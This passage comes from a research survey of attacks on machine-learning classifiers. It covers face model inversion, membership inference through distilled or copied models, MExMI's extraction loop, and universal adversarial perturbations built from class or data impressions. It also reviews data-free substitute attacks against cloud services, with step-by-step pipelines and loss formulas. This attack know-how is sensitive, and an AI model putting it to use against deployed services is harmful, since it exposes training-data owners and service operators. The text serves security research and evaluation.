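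Li and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a smaller test with labels only, in which they attacked the copy without searching further on the target. With 2,500 labels, success ranged from 16% to 39%, depending on the models and the source of the faces. They chose their victims from the people to whom the target had assigned the most generated faces, and most people would have been much harder to attack. With a generator trained on CelebA, the target assigned none of the first 2,500 faces to 88% of the 8,631 people, and 66% still had none after 20,000, so an attacker with only labels learns almost nothing about them. Li and colleagues argue that LOKT and BREP-MI would also struggle with such large models, because both need at least one image that the target assigns to the person.

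### Membership in the training set

The face attacks recover a likeness of a person, but cannot show whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues studied that question for distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Model owners commonly use distillation to make smaller models, and some researchers have proposed it as a privacy measure, reasoning that the student is never trained on the teacher's data. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, model extraction often works in much the same way, with the target as teacher and the copy as student.

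The researchers adapted Carlini and colleagues' membership inference attack. In the stronger version, they trained shadow teachers with and without the record in question, then distilled each into a shadow student using the same queries as for the real student. They then checked whether the real student's confidence on the record was closer to that of shadow students whose teachers had seen the record or those whose teachers had not. Someone who has copied a model is well placed to do this because they know which queries they used. They would also need the record and enough similar data to train the shadow teachers, which is a stronger assumption.

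Distillation reduced the attack's success on average, but the effect varied greatly between records. For 5% of the teacher's records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on shopping records and less than 4 on hospital records. Some other records gained substantial protection. In general, the records easiest to detect in the teacher were also the easiest to detect in the student.

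To find out how the information reaches the student, Jagielski and colleagues tried to infer whether a record was in the teacher's training set using only the teacher's answers to the student's queries, which did not include that record. In one example, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using its predictions on ten other photographs. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others showed red objects, which the teacher scored as slightly more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot. Across the whole dataset, this indirect attack was much weaker, identifying about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

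Attacking the student worked better than attacking the answers it had learned from. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the student contains but not how easy that information is to find. The researchers suggest that the student makes the information more accessible by interpolating between the answers. Training a copy may therefore be worthwhile even for an attacker who already has all the answers.

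Several conditions changed how much leaked:

- Overlap between the two datasets made matters worse. Near-duplicates of the teacher's records among the student's queries exposed those records more, so an attacker who already holds similar data gets a more revealing copy.
- Sharper answers leaked somewhat less. Before converting its scores to probabilities, a teacher can divide them by a number called the temperature, and low temperatures push nearly all the probability onto one class. Lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members found, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, to about a quarter. A service that returns only labels is the extreme case, which this experiment did not cover.
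- Tampering with the teacher's training data, by adding mislabelled copies of a record, made that record easier to detect in the teacher, and its exposure through the answers rose accordingly.

### Whether the reconstructed faces resemble anyone

Unlike membership inference, inversion has no definite right answer, and almost all the success rates given above for faces come from classifiers. The usual justification is that the evaluation classifier stands in for a human judge and, because its architecture differs from the target's, should reject images that merely exploit the target's quirks. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it often fails to reject them.

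The argument starts from the similarity between inversion and a lesser-known adversarial attack that produces "Type I" examples. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the input changes so much that a person would no longer recognise it, but the model still gives it the old label. Inversion searches for any image that the target model confidently assigns to a person, so it can easily produce a Type I example that looks nothing like them. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data for the same task, as the target and the evaluation classifier are.

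To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person and ran evaluation classifiers on them. In one set-up, the classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions, but under 1% of photographs of unrelated people with randomly assigned names. In another set-up, the figures were 97.6% and zero. Transferred adversarial features can explain this gap, which is too large to come from ordinary misidentification.

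They then rescored 27 combinations of attack, target and data using Gemini 2.0, a Google model for images and text. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs and used it to classify whether they showed the same individual. Attacks with success rates above 90% on the old measure stayed below 80% on the new one, and some did far worse. One attack fell from 72.5% to 1.6% when its image generator had been trained on artworks instead of photographs.

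Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. The researchers had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected. In a separate comparison with human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15% of failures, while the evaluation classifier wrongly accepted 44%. This supports the main criticism, although 44% is well below the false-positive rates of 70% to 99% that were common when Gemini served as the reference. The classifier-based scores are inflated, but the amount is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

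The dispute affects LOKT because the rescored attacks include PLG-MI, the white-box method that LOKT runs on its copies. On one CelebA model, with full access to the target's parameters, PLG-MI scored 98.7% with the evaluation classifier and 73.7% with Gemini. BREP-MI, which used only labels from a model of the same type, fell from 80.9% to 72.9%. The direct label-only search therefore did almost as well as inversion with the real weights when Gemini did the scoring. Ho and colleagues did not rescore LOKT, and their run of BREP-MI did better on the old measure than earlier runs, so the comparison is rough. Still, much of LOKT's 20-point lead on CelebA could be an artefact of the scoring.

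Nguyen and colleagues showed people five real photographs of a person and asked which of two reconstructions was closer. Participants chose LOKT's reconstruction over BREP-MI's 64% of the time, so LOKT's lead is probably at least partly real. But participants had to choose one of the two, so the study does not measure how often either image would have let someone identify the person.

Li and colleagues also found badly distorted images among a rival attack's results that still received high confidence from the evaluation model. To avoid this, they limit how far their own search can stray from typical faces. *DiffMI* (2025) averages its scores over four face recognition models and gives priority to matches with photographs of the person that the attack did not target. Using more models makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but adversarial features that transfer to all four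 would still pass.

How much a reconstruction needs to look like the person depends on what the attacker wants to do with it. A reconstruction that no human would recognise reveals little about the person's appearance. But if the target model accepts it as that person, an attacker who only wants to fool the model may not need a better likeness.

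## Using membership inference to improve a copy, and the copy to improve membership inference

Model extraction and membership inference can form a loop in which each improves the other. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) builds such a loop and tests it over several rounds of queries.

### Choosing which queries to send

Queries cost money and may attract attention, so an attacker wants to learn as much as possible from each one. Researchers who train models on expensive labels have a similar problem. They use the partly trained model to choose which examples to label next, a method called active learning. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) drew the parallel and showed that active learning methods make powerful extraction attacks.

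In a pool-based attack, the attacker collects a large pool of unlabelled records, sends a small batch to the target, trains a copy on the answers and uses that copy to choose the next batch. Xiao and colleagues built on ActiveThief, a 2020 attack of this kind, and tried three rules for choosing:

- Entropy: choose the records about which the copy is least certain, meaning those with the highest −Σ_k p(k | x) log p(k | x), where p is the copy's score for class k.
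- K-centre: choose the record whose scores on the copy are farthest from those of all the records already queried.
- Boundary distance: choose the records that need the smallest change before the copy gives them a different label.

None of these rules selects records by how closely they resemble the target's training data. To see how much that matters, Xiao and colleagues trained a target on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ran ActiveThief with three pools of 25,000 images. Fidelity was 90.32% when the pool was the other half of the images, 91.29% when half of the pool came from the target's training set, and 92.30% when the pool was the target's training set.

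### The loop

MExMI adds membership inference to ActiveThief at two points in each round:

1. The attacker sends a random first batch from the pool to the target and records the scores.
2. The attacker trains shadow models on a small sample and uses their outputs to train a membership classifier.
3. The attacker applies this classifier to the target's scores for every record queried so far. Likely members get five times as much weight as the others in the copy's training loss.
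4. The attacker trains the copy on the weighted records.
5. The attacker runs the membership classifier on the copy's scores for the rest of the pool, and sets aside the likely non-members for this round.
6. The attacker applies one of the three selection rules to the remaining records, sends the chosen batch to the target and returns to step 3.

Step 5 requires no queries to the target because the copy runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker could get more reliable results by sending the whole pool to the target, but would use far more queries than the copy was supposed to need.

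The difficulty lies in step 2. Shadow models normally need about as much data as the target, drawn from the same distribution, whereas this attacker has a few thousand records from a mixed pool. Xiao and colleagues rate candidate shadow models with the score

Q = −log₁₀(l) × n^0.05,

where l is the shadow model's training loss and n is the number of records it was trained on. They reason that a model worth stealing fits its own training data closely, so a good shadow model should too. The small exponent means that n hardly matters. With Q at 6 or more, the membership classifier was almost as accurate as one built from the target's real training set, even with only 2,000 records. At that size, a Q of 6 requires a training loss of about 0.00008, so the shadow model has to fit its records almost perfectly.

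After the last query, the attacker runs membership inference on the whole pool to get a final list of likely training records. The target has labelled few of them and the attacker has no queries left, so the attacker uses semi-supervised learning, which trains the copy on labelled and unlabelled data together. For images, Xiao and colleagues used MixMatch, which averages the copy's predictions on several altered versions of each unlabelled image to produce a label, then trains the copy on these labels alongside the target's.

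They intended this step to improve accuracy, not fidelity, because training on guessed labels can make the copy behave less like the target. Fidelity also rose, however. The main target labelled 96.10% of test images correctly, so a copy that became more accurate usually agreed with it more often.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The pool in the main experiment combined the target's entire training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 images from ImageNet32, a collection of varied photographs reduced to the same size. The attacker sent eight batches of 2,000 images, received all ten scores for each image, and used the target's architecture for the copy. The table gives the fidelity of the final copies.

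| Attack | Entropy | K-centre | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief alone | 84.65% | 86.26% | 82.93% |
| With pool filter only (step 5) | 85.38% | 85.84% | 86.17% |
| With weighting only (step 3) | 85.48% | 87.68% | 84.57% |
| With filter and weighting | 89.10% | 90.16% | 90.14% |
| Full MExMI, with semi-supervised step | 92.41% | 94.06% | 94.07% |
| ActiveThief, only training images in pool | 93.31% | 93.71% | 93.66% |

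The largest gain, 11.14 percentage points, came with the boundary-distance rule. But that rule had the weakest starting point, and an attacker who would otherwise have used k-centre gains only about 7.8 points.

With the boundary-distance rule, the filter alone added 3.24 points and the weighting alone added 1.64, but together they added 7.21. The pattern was the same for the other two rules. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the two uses of membership inference reinforce each other. This may be because the weighting makes the copy fit the training images more closely, which makes filtering with the copy more accurate.

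The semi-supervised step added another 3.93 points, but it is unclear how much of this came from membership inference, because semi-supervised learning often helps when labels are scarce and the researchers did not test it on randomly chosen images from the pool. When they replaced the semi-supervised step with more ordinary techniques, richer data augmentation (training on altered versions of the images) and averaging several copies, fidelity reached 92.84%.

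The attack still worked when the target returned only its highest score for each image. In this setting, fidelity rose from 79.53% with ActiveThief to 91.00% with MExMI. The gain was smaller on AG's News, a set of news articles in four categories, where 30,000 queries gave 88.49% instead of 85.03% with the k-centre rule.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, membership inference on the copy reached a precision of up to 84.13% and found up to 75.93% of the members. The *ML-Leaks* attack, run directly on the target, reached a precision of only 75.25%, although it had to query the whole pool. But all the non-members in this pool came from ImageNet32, so an attacker could score well by telling the two collections apart, without detecting whether the target had trained on a particular image. If the two best figures came from the same run, the attack also wrongly flagged about 7% of the non-members,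 far above the 0.1% at which Carlini and colleagues compared attacks. These problems matter little for copying, since a CIFAR-10 image that the target never saw is still a useful query, but they matter a great deal if the aim is to prove that someone's record was in the training set.

A gain in a copy's fidelity does not reliably predict a gain in how often adversarial examples made on it fool the target. In the doctoral thesis *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (2025), Xiao reports this rate for CIFAR-10 copies. MExMI raised it from 51.76% to 63.87% with the entropy rule, but only from 57.59% to 58.57% with the boundary-distance rule, which had gained most in fidelity. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) found that copies with similar fidelity to a target also differed widely in other measures, such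 as how fairly they treated different groups of people.

### A test on Huawei's cloud service

Xiao and colleagues also attacked a model on ModelArts, Huawei's service for training and hosting models. They trained the target there themselves, on photographs of house numbers, without knowing its architecture. The service returned only the five highest scores, rounded to three decimal places, so they replaced the membership classifier with a threshold on the copy's scores. After 7,000 queries, the copy's fidelity was 90.32%, or 89.45% without the semi-supervised step, and every version of MExMI did better than ActiveThief. Membership inference on the copy had a precision of 87.78% and found 91.77% of the members, almost exactly matching a direct attack on the target.

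The test shows that the method works through a commercial interface with limited outputs, but gives little evidence of the value of choosing queries well. The pool held 2,500 images of house numbers and 5,000 ImageNet32 images, so the attacker queried 93% of it. A direct membership attack on the whole pool would have needed only slightly more queries, compared with about nine times as many on CIFAR-10.

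### When the attacker has no training records

In the main experiment, the attacker's pool contained every training image. Xiao and colleagues also varied the proportion of training images while keeping the pool at 150,000 images. For this test, they used the boundary-distance rule and 16,000 queries.

| Attack | No training images in pool | 25% | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief alone | 76.30% | 81.07% | 82.93% |
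| With pool filter only | 74.23% | 83.91% | 86.17% |
| With weighting only | 76.29% | 83.55% | 84.57% |
| With filter and weighting | 77.40% | 89.99% | 90.14% |
| Full MExMI | 79.11% | 92.91% | 94.07% |

When the pool contains no training images, the gain from MExMI falls to 2.81 points, about a quarter of the gain with them. More than half of this comes from the semi-supervised step. Weighting alone makes no difference, and filtering alone lowers fidelity by about two points. Xiao and colleagues explain that the filter finds no training images and so discards most of the pool, leaving active learning too few images to choose from. An attacker would not know in advance whether the pool contained training records, but a filter that rejected nearly everything would suggest that it contained few or none.

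Having training images in the pool also helps an attacker more than using MExMI does. An attacker with no training images reaches 79.11% with full MExMI, while ActiveThief alone reaches 82.93% when a third of the pool consists of training images. The attack therefore seems most dangerous for models trained on public data, such as photographs from the web, because an attacker can collect those too but is much less likely to have private data such as a hospital's records.

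But the experiment probably makes the attacker's position look worse than it often is. If ImageNet32 images replaced the training images, as seems likely, the first pool contained neither training records nor any other CIFAR-10 images. The earlier test with three pools separated these two disadvantages, and CIFAR-10 images that the target had never seen gave a fidelity only two points lower than the training images did. An attacker with similar data might therefore get much of the benefit of MExMI without having any training records. Xiao and colleagues did not run the full loop on such a pool, so this remains a guess.

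### Improving a copy with reconstructed images

An attacker with no training records could instead try to reconstruct some and use those as queries. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INVERSENET*, tested this with a target that returned only labels and a public dataset that did not overlap with the training set. Their attack has four stages:

1. The attacker selects public images that differ as much as possible from one another, has the target label them and trains a first copy.
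2. The attacker uses this copy to find the public images farthest from any class boundary, on the assumption that the target will also be confident about them, and has the target label these too.
3. The attacker trains a second network, G, to turn the target's answers back into images. Given the answer for one class, G produces an image to represent it. The attacker makes more images by varying the input to G and by cropping, rotating and blurring the results.
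4. The attacker has the target label these images and retrains the copy with them.

In most tests, the first two stages each used 45% of the queries and the last used 10%. With 10,000 queries, fidelity was 93.2% for a model that recognised handwritten digits, 86.1% for one that recognised traffic signs and 75.4% for a CIFAR-10 model. Gong and colleagues also copied a three-category pornography filter on Alibaba's cloud service. Fidelity was 76.87% after 1,000 queries and 80.53% after 5,000.

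The reconstructed images contributed little to these results. When Gong and colleagues sent no reconstructed images as queries in the last stage, fidelity fell by only about two points, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 4,000 made almost no difference. Increasing the queries in the second stage by the same amount raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 70.28% to 75.55%. This gain of about five points is larger than the loss from sending no reconstructed images, so the confident public images must do more than improve the reconstructions. Most likely they are good training examples for the copy.

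The design of G may explain why its images add so little. When the target returns only labels, G receives the same input for every image in a class. If G is trained to minimise the squared error, its best possible output is the average of the public images that the target put in that class. For the digit model, the public images were handwritten letters, so the "reconstructed" zero would be an average of the letters that the target labelled as zeros. Such an image shows how the target labels public data, which the attacker already knew from the second stage, and contains no further detail from the training set.

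Researchers also disagree about how much InverseNet improves on simpler attacks. Gong and colleagues report that InverseNet had higher fidelity than ActiveThief at every number of queries they tried, whereas Xiao and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because it performed about as well as ActiveThief with 16,000 queries. The fidelity figures for InverseNet and MExMI are not comparable, since MExMI received scores as well as labels, attacked a different network and had training images in its pool. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) proposes a common framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers, partly to address such differences.

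### Later work on membership inference from copies

More recent studies have examined one half of the loop, in which a better copy improves membership inference. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents MEBooster, an addition to existing extraction attacks. It starts the copy from estimates of some of the target's weights and makes the copy wider than the target to allow for errors in those estimates. According to Xiao's thesis, adding MEBooster to ActiveThief on CIFAR-10 raised fidelity from 83.54% to 87.86% and membership inference accuracy on the copy from 68.00% to 78.70%.

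On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, MEBooster raised the fidelity of one copy from 58.63% to 94.32%, but membership inference stayed close to chance, at 50.41% before and 50.67% after. The most likely reason is that the target itself behaved almost identically on members and non-members, so even a perfect copy would have revealed little about membership.

*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses a copy to reduce the number of target queries needed for membership inference when the target returns only labels. A direct attack has to measure how far a record lies from a class boundary by repeatedly altering it and checking whether the label changes, which takes about 10,000 queries per record. LoMime measures these distances on the copy instead. To make the copy, the attacker starts with a set of records about a tenth the size of the training set and randomly alters their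 features to produce variants. The attacker then chooses which variants to query by a method adapted from *Marich* (2023), favouring those that the copy is uncertain about and that lie near records on which the copy and target disagree.

On a set of shopping records, the results depended heavily on the number of queries:

| Queries | Fidelity of copy | Accuracy of membership inference on copy |
|---|---|---|
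| 10,000 | 59.2% | 56.3% |
| 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 1 million | 96.2% | 85.0% |

The same attack on the target was 84.9% accurate. A million queries would be enough to attack only 100 records directly, or 1% of the training set, so copying takes fewer queries for anyone testing more than that. The copy was less useful on hospital records. Even after a million queries, accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 81.0% on the target, and the copy did noticeably worse at low false-positive rates.

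These targets were also easier to attack than a well-trained model would be, because Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted them. The targets classified nearly all their training records correctly but only 54% to 66% of new ones. Unlike MExMI, LoMime does not use the members it identifies to improve the copy, so it is unknown whether MExMI's loop would work with labels alone.

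## Making adversarial perturbations from images recovered from a model

Recovered images are useful to an attacker who wants a single perturbation that will work on photographs they have not yet seen. Computing one normally takes a sample of the images the model was built to classify, and an attacker who has the model but no data can try to recover that sample from it. An attacker who only wants the model to misclassify one particular photograph doesn't need training images, because they can start from the photograph itself.

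### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a fixed change δ that alters the model's label for almost any input. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as a δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for almost all x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a limit small enough to make the change hard to see. The success rate, or fooling rate, is the share of images whose label changes. It differs slightly from an error rate, because some labels were wrong to begin with.

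The original method computes δ from real images. It starts with δ = 0 and goes through the images one at a time. If the model still gives an image its original label after δ is added, the method finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across a class boundary, adds that change to δ, and shrinks the total to fit the limit. It repeats this until δ works on enough of the images. Chaubey and colleagues explain that this works because the boundaries near different images are geometrically related, so the same change can move many images across a boundary.

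### Class impressions

In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) made universal perturbations without any real images. They assumed white-box access and attacked six networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes.

Their attack first recovers images that they call class impressions. Starting from random pixels, the attacker changes an image x to

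maximise s_c(x) over x,

where s_c is the network's score for class c before the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities. The usual form of model inversion maximises the probability p(c | x) instead. But a search can raise that probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes, which does little to make the image more typical of class c.

During the search, the attacker slightly rotates, rescales, crops and recolours the image and adds noise, so that the result still works after small changes. The search stops at a confidence level chosen at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and difficult images. Mopuri and colleagues made ten impressions per class, or 10,000 for each network.

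They then used the impressions to train a generator, which turns ten random numbers into a perturbation v that changes no pixel by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The generator minimises the sum of two losses. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − p(c | x + v)),

where c is the network's label for the unaltered impression x. It falls as the network becomes less confident in that label. The diversity loss is

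L_d = −Σ d(P(x + v_i), P(x + v_j)), summed over pairs of perturbations,

where P is the network's full list of class probabilities and d is a distance between two such lists. This loss falls when different perturbations lead to different outputs, which stops the generator from producing the same perturbation every time.

### Recovered images compared with real ones

Mopuri and colleagues tested the perturbations on 50,000 real photographs. The table gives average success rates against the network used to make each perturbation and against the other five. The last column averages the 30 rates they report for pairs of different networks.

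| Images used to make the perturbation | Success on the same network | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs (original method) | 84.67% | about 52% |
| Class impressions | 76.41% | about 56% |
| None (earlier method without data) | 56.58% | about 36% |
| None (random noise of similar strength) | 10.30% | not applicable |

The average of 76.41% is probably slightly too low. One of the paper's tables gives a success rate of 72.84% for the network VGG-19, and another gives 69.45%. The lower figure looks like a copying error, because it is also the rate at which perturbations made on VGG-19 fooled a different network, VGG-16. With 72.84%, the average would be 76.97%.

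Class impressions did nearly as well as real photographs on five of the six networks, where the gap in success rate was between about 1 and 11 percentage points. On ResNet-152, the deepest network, the success rate was 60.72% with impressions and 84.0% with photographs. Impressions may be poorer substitutes for real images when the network is deeper, but a single network is little evidence for this.

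It is also unclear how much the content of the impressions matters. The earlier method uses no images, so it has to disrupt the network's internal activations instead of directly lowering the network's confidence in a label. Any suitable images would make the direct approach possible. Mopuri and colleagues did not train their generator on unrelated public photographs for comparison, so we don't know whether images recovered from the network work better than images anyone can download.

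### What to expect from an imperfect copy

An attacker with only a copied model would have to use the copy to make both the impressions and the perturbation, then rely on the perturbation transferring to the target. The study included no copied models, but its results for pairs of different networks, with success rates from 43% to 75%, give a rough idea of what to expect. On average, perturbations made from real photographs did no better than those made from impressions, although the two methods also compute the perturbation differently.

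Perturbations transferred better between similar architectures. Those made on VGG-19 worked on 69.45% of images against the closely related VGG-16, whereas those made on the much shallower VGG-F worked on only 43.22% against ResNet-152. Mopuri and colleagues also trained one generator on three networks at once, and its perturbations succeeded 68.52% of the time against the other three, compared with between 52% and 61% for generators trained on just one of those networks. An attacker could do the same by training several copies with different architectures on one set of recorded answers, which would take no extra queries.

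A reasonable guess is that a perturbation made on a fairly good copy would change the target's label for about half of all images. A copy might do better than these six networks because it learns from the target's own answers, or worse because all six learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which an attacker may not have. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the stand-in models learned from separately collected images that did not overlap with the target's training data. When the stand-ins distinguished only two classes, fixed perturbations did not work well against ImageNet models.

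Mopuri and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model is trained on altered images with their correct labels. They trained one network further on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images. After two passes over the data, the perturbations' success rate fell from 75.28% to 62.51%. When they retrained the generator against the hardened network, the rate rose to 68.72%, and further rounds did not make the network much more robust. An attacker working from a copy would probably need to copy the hardened network before retraining the generator. Otherwise they would have only the perturbations made for the old version, which still worked more than 60% of the time in this test.

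### Data impressions

Class impressions push the network towards a single class, whereas a real photograph often also gets some probability for similar classes. A photograph of a cat, for example, may get a small score for "dog" but almost none for "aeroplane". Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce this pattern in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*.

They estimated how similar the network considers two classes from the weights in its last layer. If w_i and w_j are the weights leading to classes i and j, the similarity is

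C(i, j) = w_i·w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖).

For each class, the attacker rescales these similarities and uses them to set up a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The attacker draws a list y from it and then, starting from noise, searches for an image x whose output matches that list:

minimise −Σ_k y_k log p(k | x) over x.

A scaling factor β controls how the probability is spread across classes. When β is very small, nearly all of it goes to one class, and the resulting image is essentially a class impression. Larger values give more varied images.

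Nayak and colleagues trained the same kind of perturbation generator on both types of image. Data impressions raised the success rate from 90.18% to 94.23% on a CIFAR-10 network, from 91.29% to 96.37% on Fashion-MNIST and from 91.10% to 96.45% on handwritten digits. These tasks are much simpler than ImageNet. The comparison also covers only attacks on the network the images came from, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker with a copy would do.

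Data impressions can also replace real images in training. A smaller network trained to imitate the CIFAR-10 network reached 69.56% accuracy with 40,000 data impressions, compared with 80.08% with the 50,000 real training images.

### Useful images and private records

None of these results shows that an attacker recovered anyone's private data. Nayak and colleagues describe their images as "visually far away from the training data", although some contain recognisable parts of objects. Mopuri and colleagues' class impressions show patterns typical of a class, such as "squirrel monkey", in several positions and orientations within one image. Neither study tested whether a recovered image matched a particular training photograph.

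A high success rate does not show that the recovered images reveal training data, because the generator only needs images that the network treats like real ones. Nayak and colleagues liken data impressions to adversarial examples made with no limit on the size of the change. Ho and colleagues found a similar problem among reconstructed faces, some of which were Type I examples, meaning that a model accepts them as a person they do not resemble. To demonstrate a privacy breach, researchers would need to show that the recovered images are closer to specific training records than to similar records outside the training set.

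A model's owner who finds the recovered images unrecognisable may conclude that they are harmless, but an attacker could still use them to make adversarial perturbations. The privacy risk is lower than with face recognition models because the classes in these experiments were objects, clothes and digits instead of individual people.

### Copying and attacking without real images

Data-free substitute training skips the recovery of images. The attacker sends artificial images to the target, trains a copy on the answers and makes adversarial examples on the copy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) say in *DaST* that they were the first to do this without any real data.

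They trained a generator and a copy against each other. Given random numbers z and a class n, the generator produces an image x, which the attacker sends to the target. Let d be the difference between the target's answer and the copy's answer. The copy learns to minimise d, while the generator learns to minimise

e^(−d) − 0.2 log q(n | x),

where q(n | x) is the copy's score for class n. The first term rewards images on which the copy still disagrees with the target. The second rewards images that the copy assigns to class n, so that the queries cover every class. As in LOKT, the generator's gradients come from the copy.

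Zhou and colleagues tested the copies by altering real test images one at a time. The table shows how often the altered images fooled the target when any wrong label counted as success. All the rates are for one attack method, which repeats small gradient steps. For comparison, the last column gives the rate for a model trained on real data instead of the target's answers.

| Target model | Target's answers | Accuracy of copy | Success using copy | Success using model trained on real data |
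|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Scores | 97.82% | 96.36% | 85.70% |
| Handwritten digits | Labels | 83.95% | 64.61% | 85.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scores | 25.15% | 59.71% | 59.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 20.35% | 28.42% | 59.18% |
| Digit model on Microsoft Azure | Scores | 79.35% | 96.42% | 66.25% |
| Digit model on Microsoft Azure | Labels | 90.75% | 98.35% | 66.25% |

The Azure model was an example from the service's own tutorial, and the researchers put it online as a web service. Its accuracy was only 91.93%, so the high success rates against it are weak evidence of how the attack would do against better models.

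A copy's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked for making perturbations. The CIFAR-10 copy trained on scores misclassified about three-quarters of the test images, yet it worked as well as a network trained on the real data. The copy's architecture mattered more. Against the same CIFAR-10 target, a VGG-16 network, the success rate was 93.13% with a VGG-13 copy but 31.70% with a ResNet-18 copy, even though the ResNet-18 copy's perturbations were larger.

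The label-only version of the attack also needed 20 million queries on Azure to reach its full success rate. A direct attack on the same model, also using only labels, took about 671 queries per adversarial example and always succeeded. Copying the model would therefore save queries only for an attacker who wanted more than about 30,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues argue that their queries are harder to trace, because a direct attack repeatedly sends variations of the same image.

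The method also relies on real data more than its name suggests. The published algorithm trains the copy until its accuracy and attack success stop improving, and measuring either requires real test images. An attacker without them would not know when to stop. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) presents a method that keeps the copy's accuracy steady throughout the attack, which should make the choice of stopping point matter less.

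### Queries from image generators

More recent attacks replace the specially trained generator with a public diffusion model, which generates images from text descriptions. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that one such attack, using 10,000 queries, copied models about as well as earlier attacks did with millions.

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a diffusion model for pictures of each class by name, trained a copy of the target on 200,000 of them, and then refined the copy with the target's labels. With 150,000 queries, 70.79% of the resulting adversarial examples fooled a CIFAR-10 target, compared with 11.94% for DaST and 55.43% for the best rival method. Zhou and colleagues reported a much higher rate for DaST, 28.42%, which shows how much these rates depend on the models, perturbation sizes and number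 of queries.

This copy was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the researchers sent the target any queries, and 200,000 queries raised this to only 87.86%, so most of its accuracy did not come from the target. An attacker can evidently build a useful stand-in for a model that classifies everyday objects while learning very little about its training set. A diffusion model would probably help less with specialised data, such as a hospital's scans, but Shi and colleagues did not test that.

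They also found that the copy's accuracy kept rising as they trained it on generated images, but its attack success peaked within the first five passes over the data and then gradually fell. They recommend stopping training early if the aim is to make adversarial examples.

### The search for a full demonstration

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that model theft can enable the recovery of private training data or improved adversarial examples. But a search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that copies a model, recovers images from the copy and uses them to attack the original. The single search did not cover other sites or look specifically for recent work on universal perturbations made without data, so it could easily have missed one.

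The closest study it found is by Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*. It also chains three attacks, but starts with membership inference:

1. The attacker generates images of each class with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model.
2. The attacker sends each image to the target twice, once with a little added noise, and keeps those for which the answer barely changes. The researchers call these images "member data".
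3. The attacker produces many variations of the selected images and trains a copy on the target's answers to them.
4. The attacker makes adversarial examples on the copy and uses them against the target.

When the attacker saw only the labels that a CIFAR-10 target returned, 90.65% of the examples fooled it, compared with 44.72% for DaST. The attacker has just generated the "member data", so they reveal no one's training records. Step 2 selects images that the target classifies consistently, which makes them good templates for further queries.

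Recent studies of combined attacks do not fill the gap either. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) leaves out model stealing on the grounds that it only turns a black-box model into a white-box one. According to the 2026 survey by Duddu and colleagues, reconstructing data from a copied model and using reconstructed data to make adversarial examples are both unexplored, although class impressions are arguably an example of the second.

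One reason for the gap may be that recovering images from the copied model often adds little. An attacker who copied a model by querying it already has the query images and the target's outputs, and could use these to compute a universal perturbation. Recovering images would be worthwhile only if they represented the target's classes better than the queries did. A convincing test would therefore use the same copy to compare perturbations made from three sets of images: the recovered images, the original queries and unrelated public photographs. Recovery has a clearer purpose when an attacker obtains a model without querying it, for example from a customer's device, and has no images to go with it.

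## Copied models used against commercial services

Since 2016, researchers have tried the shorter chain, from a copied model straight to adversarial examples, on commercial services. Some companies have also tried it on their own systems.

### Growing a query set from 100 images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. As in the later test on Huawei's ModelArts, the researchers had each service train the target model, here on a standard set of handwritten digits. They then attacked it without knowing its parameters or how the service had trained it. They used only the labels the models returned, although Amazon also returned scores.

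The attack starts with about 100 images and uses the copy to generate the rest of the queries:

1. The target labels every image in the attacker's set.
2. The attacker trains a copy on the labelled images.
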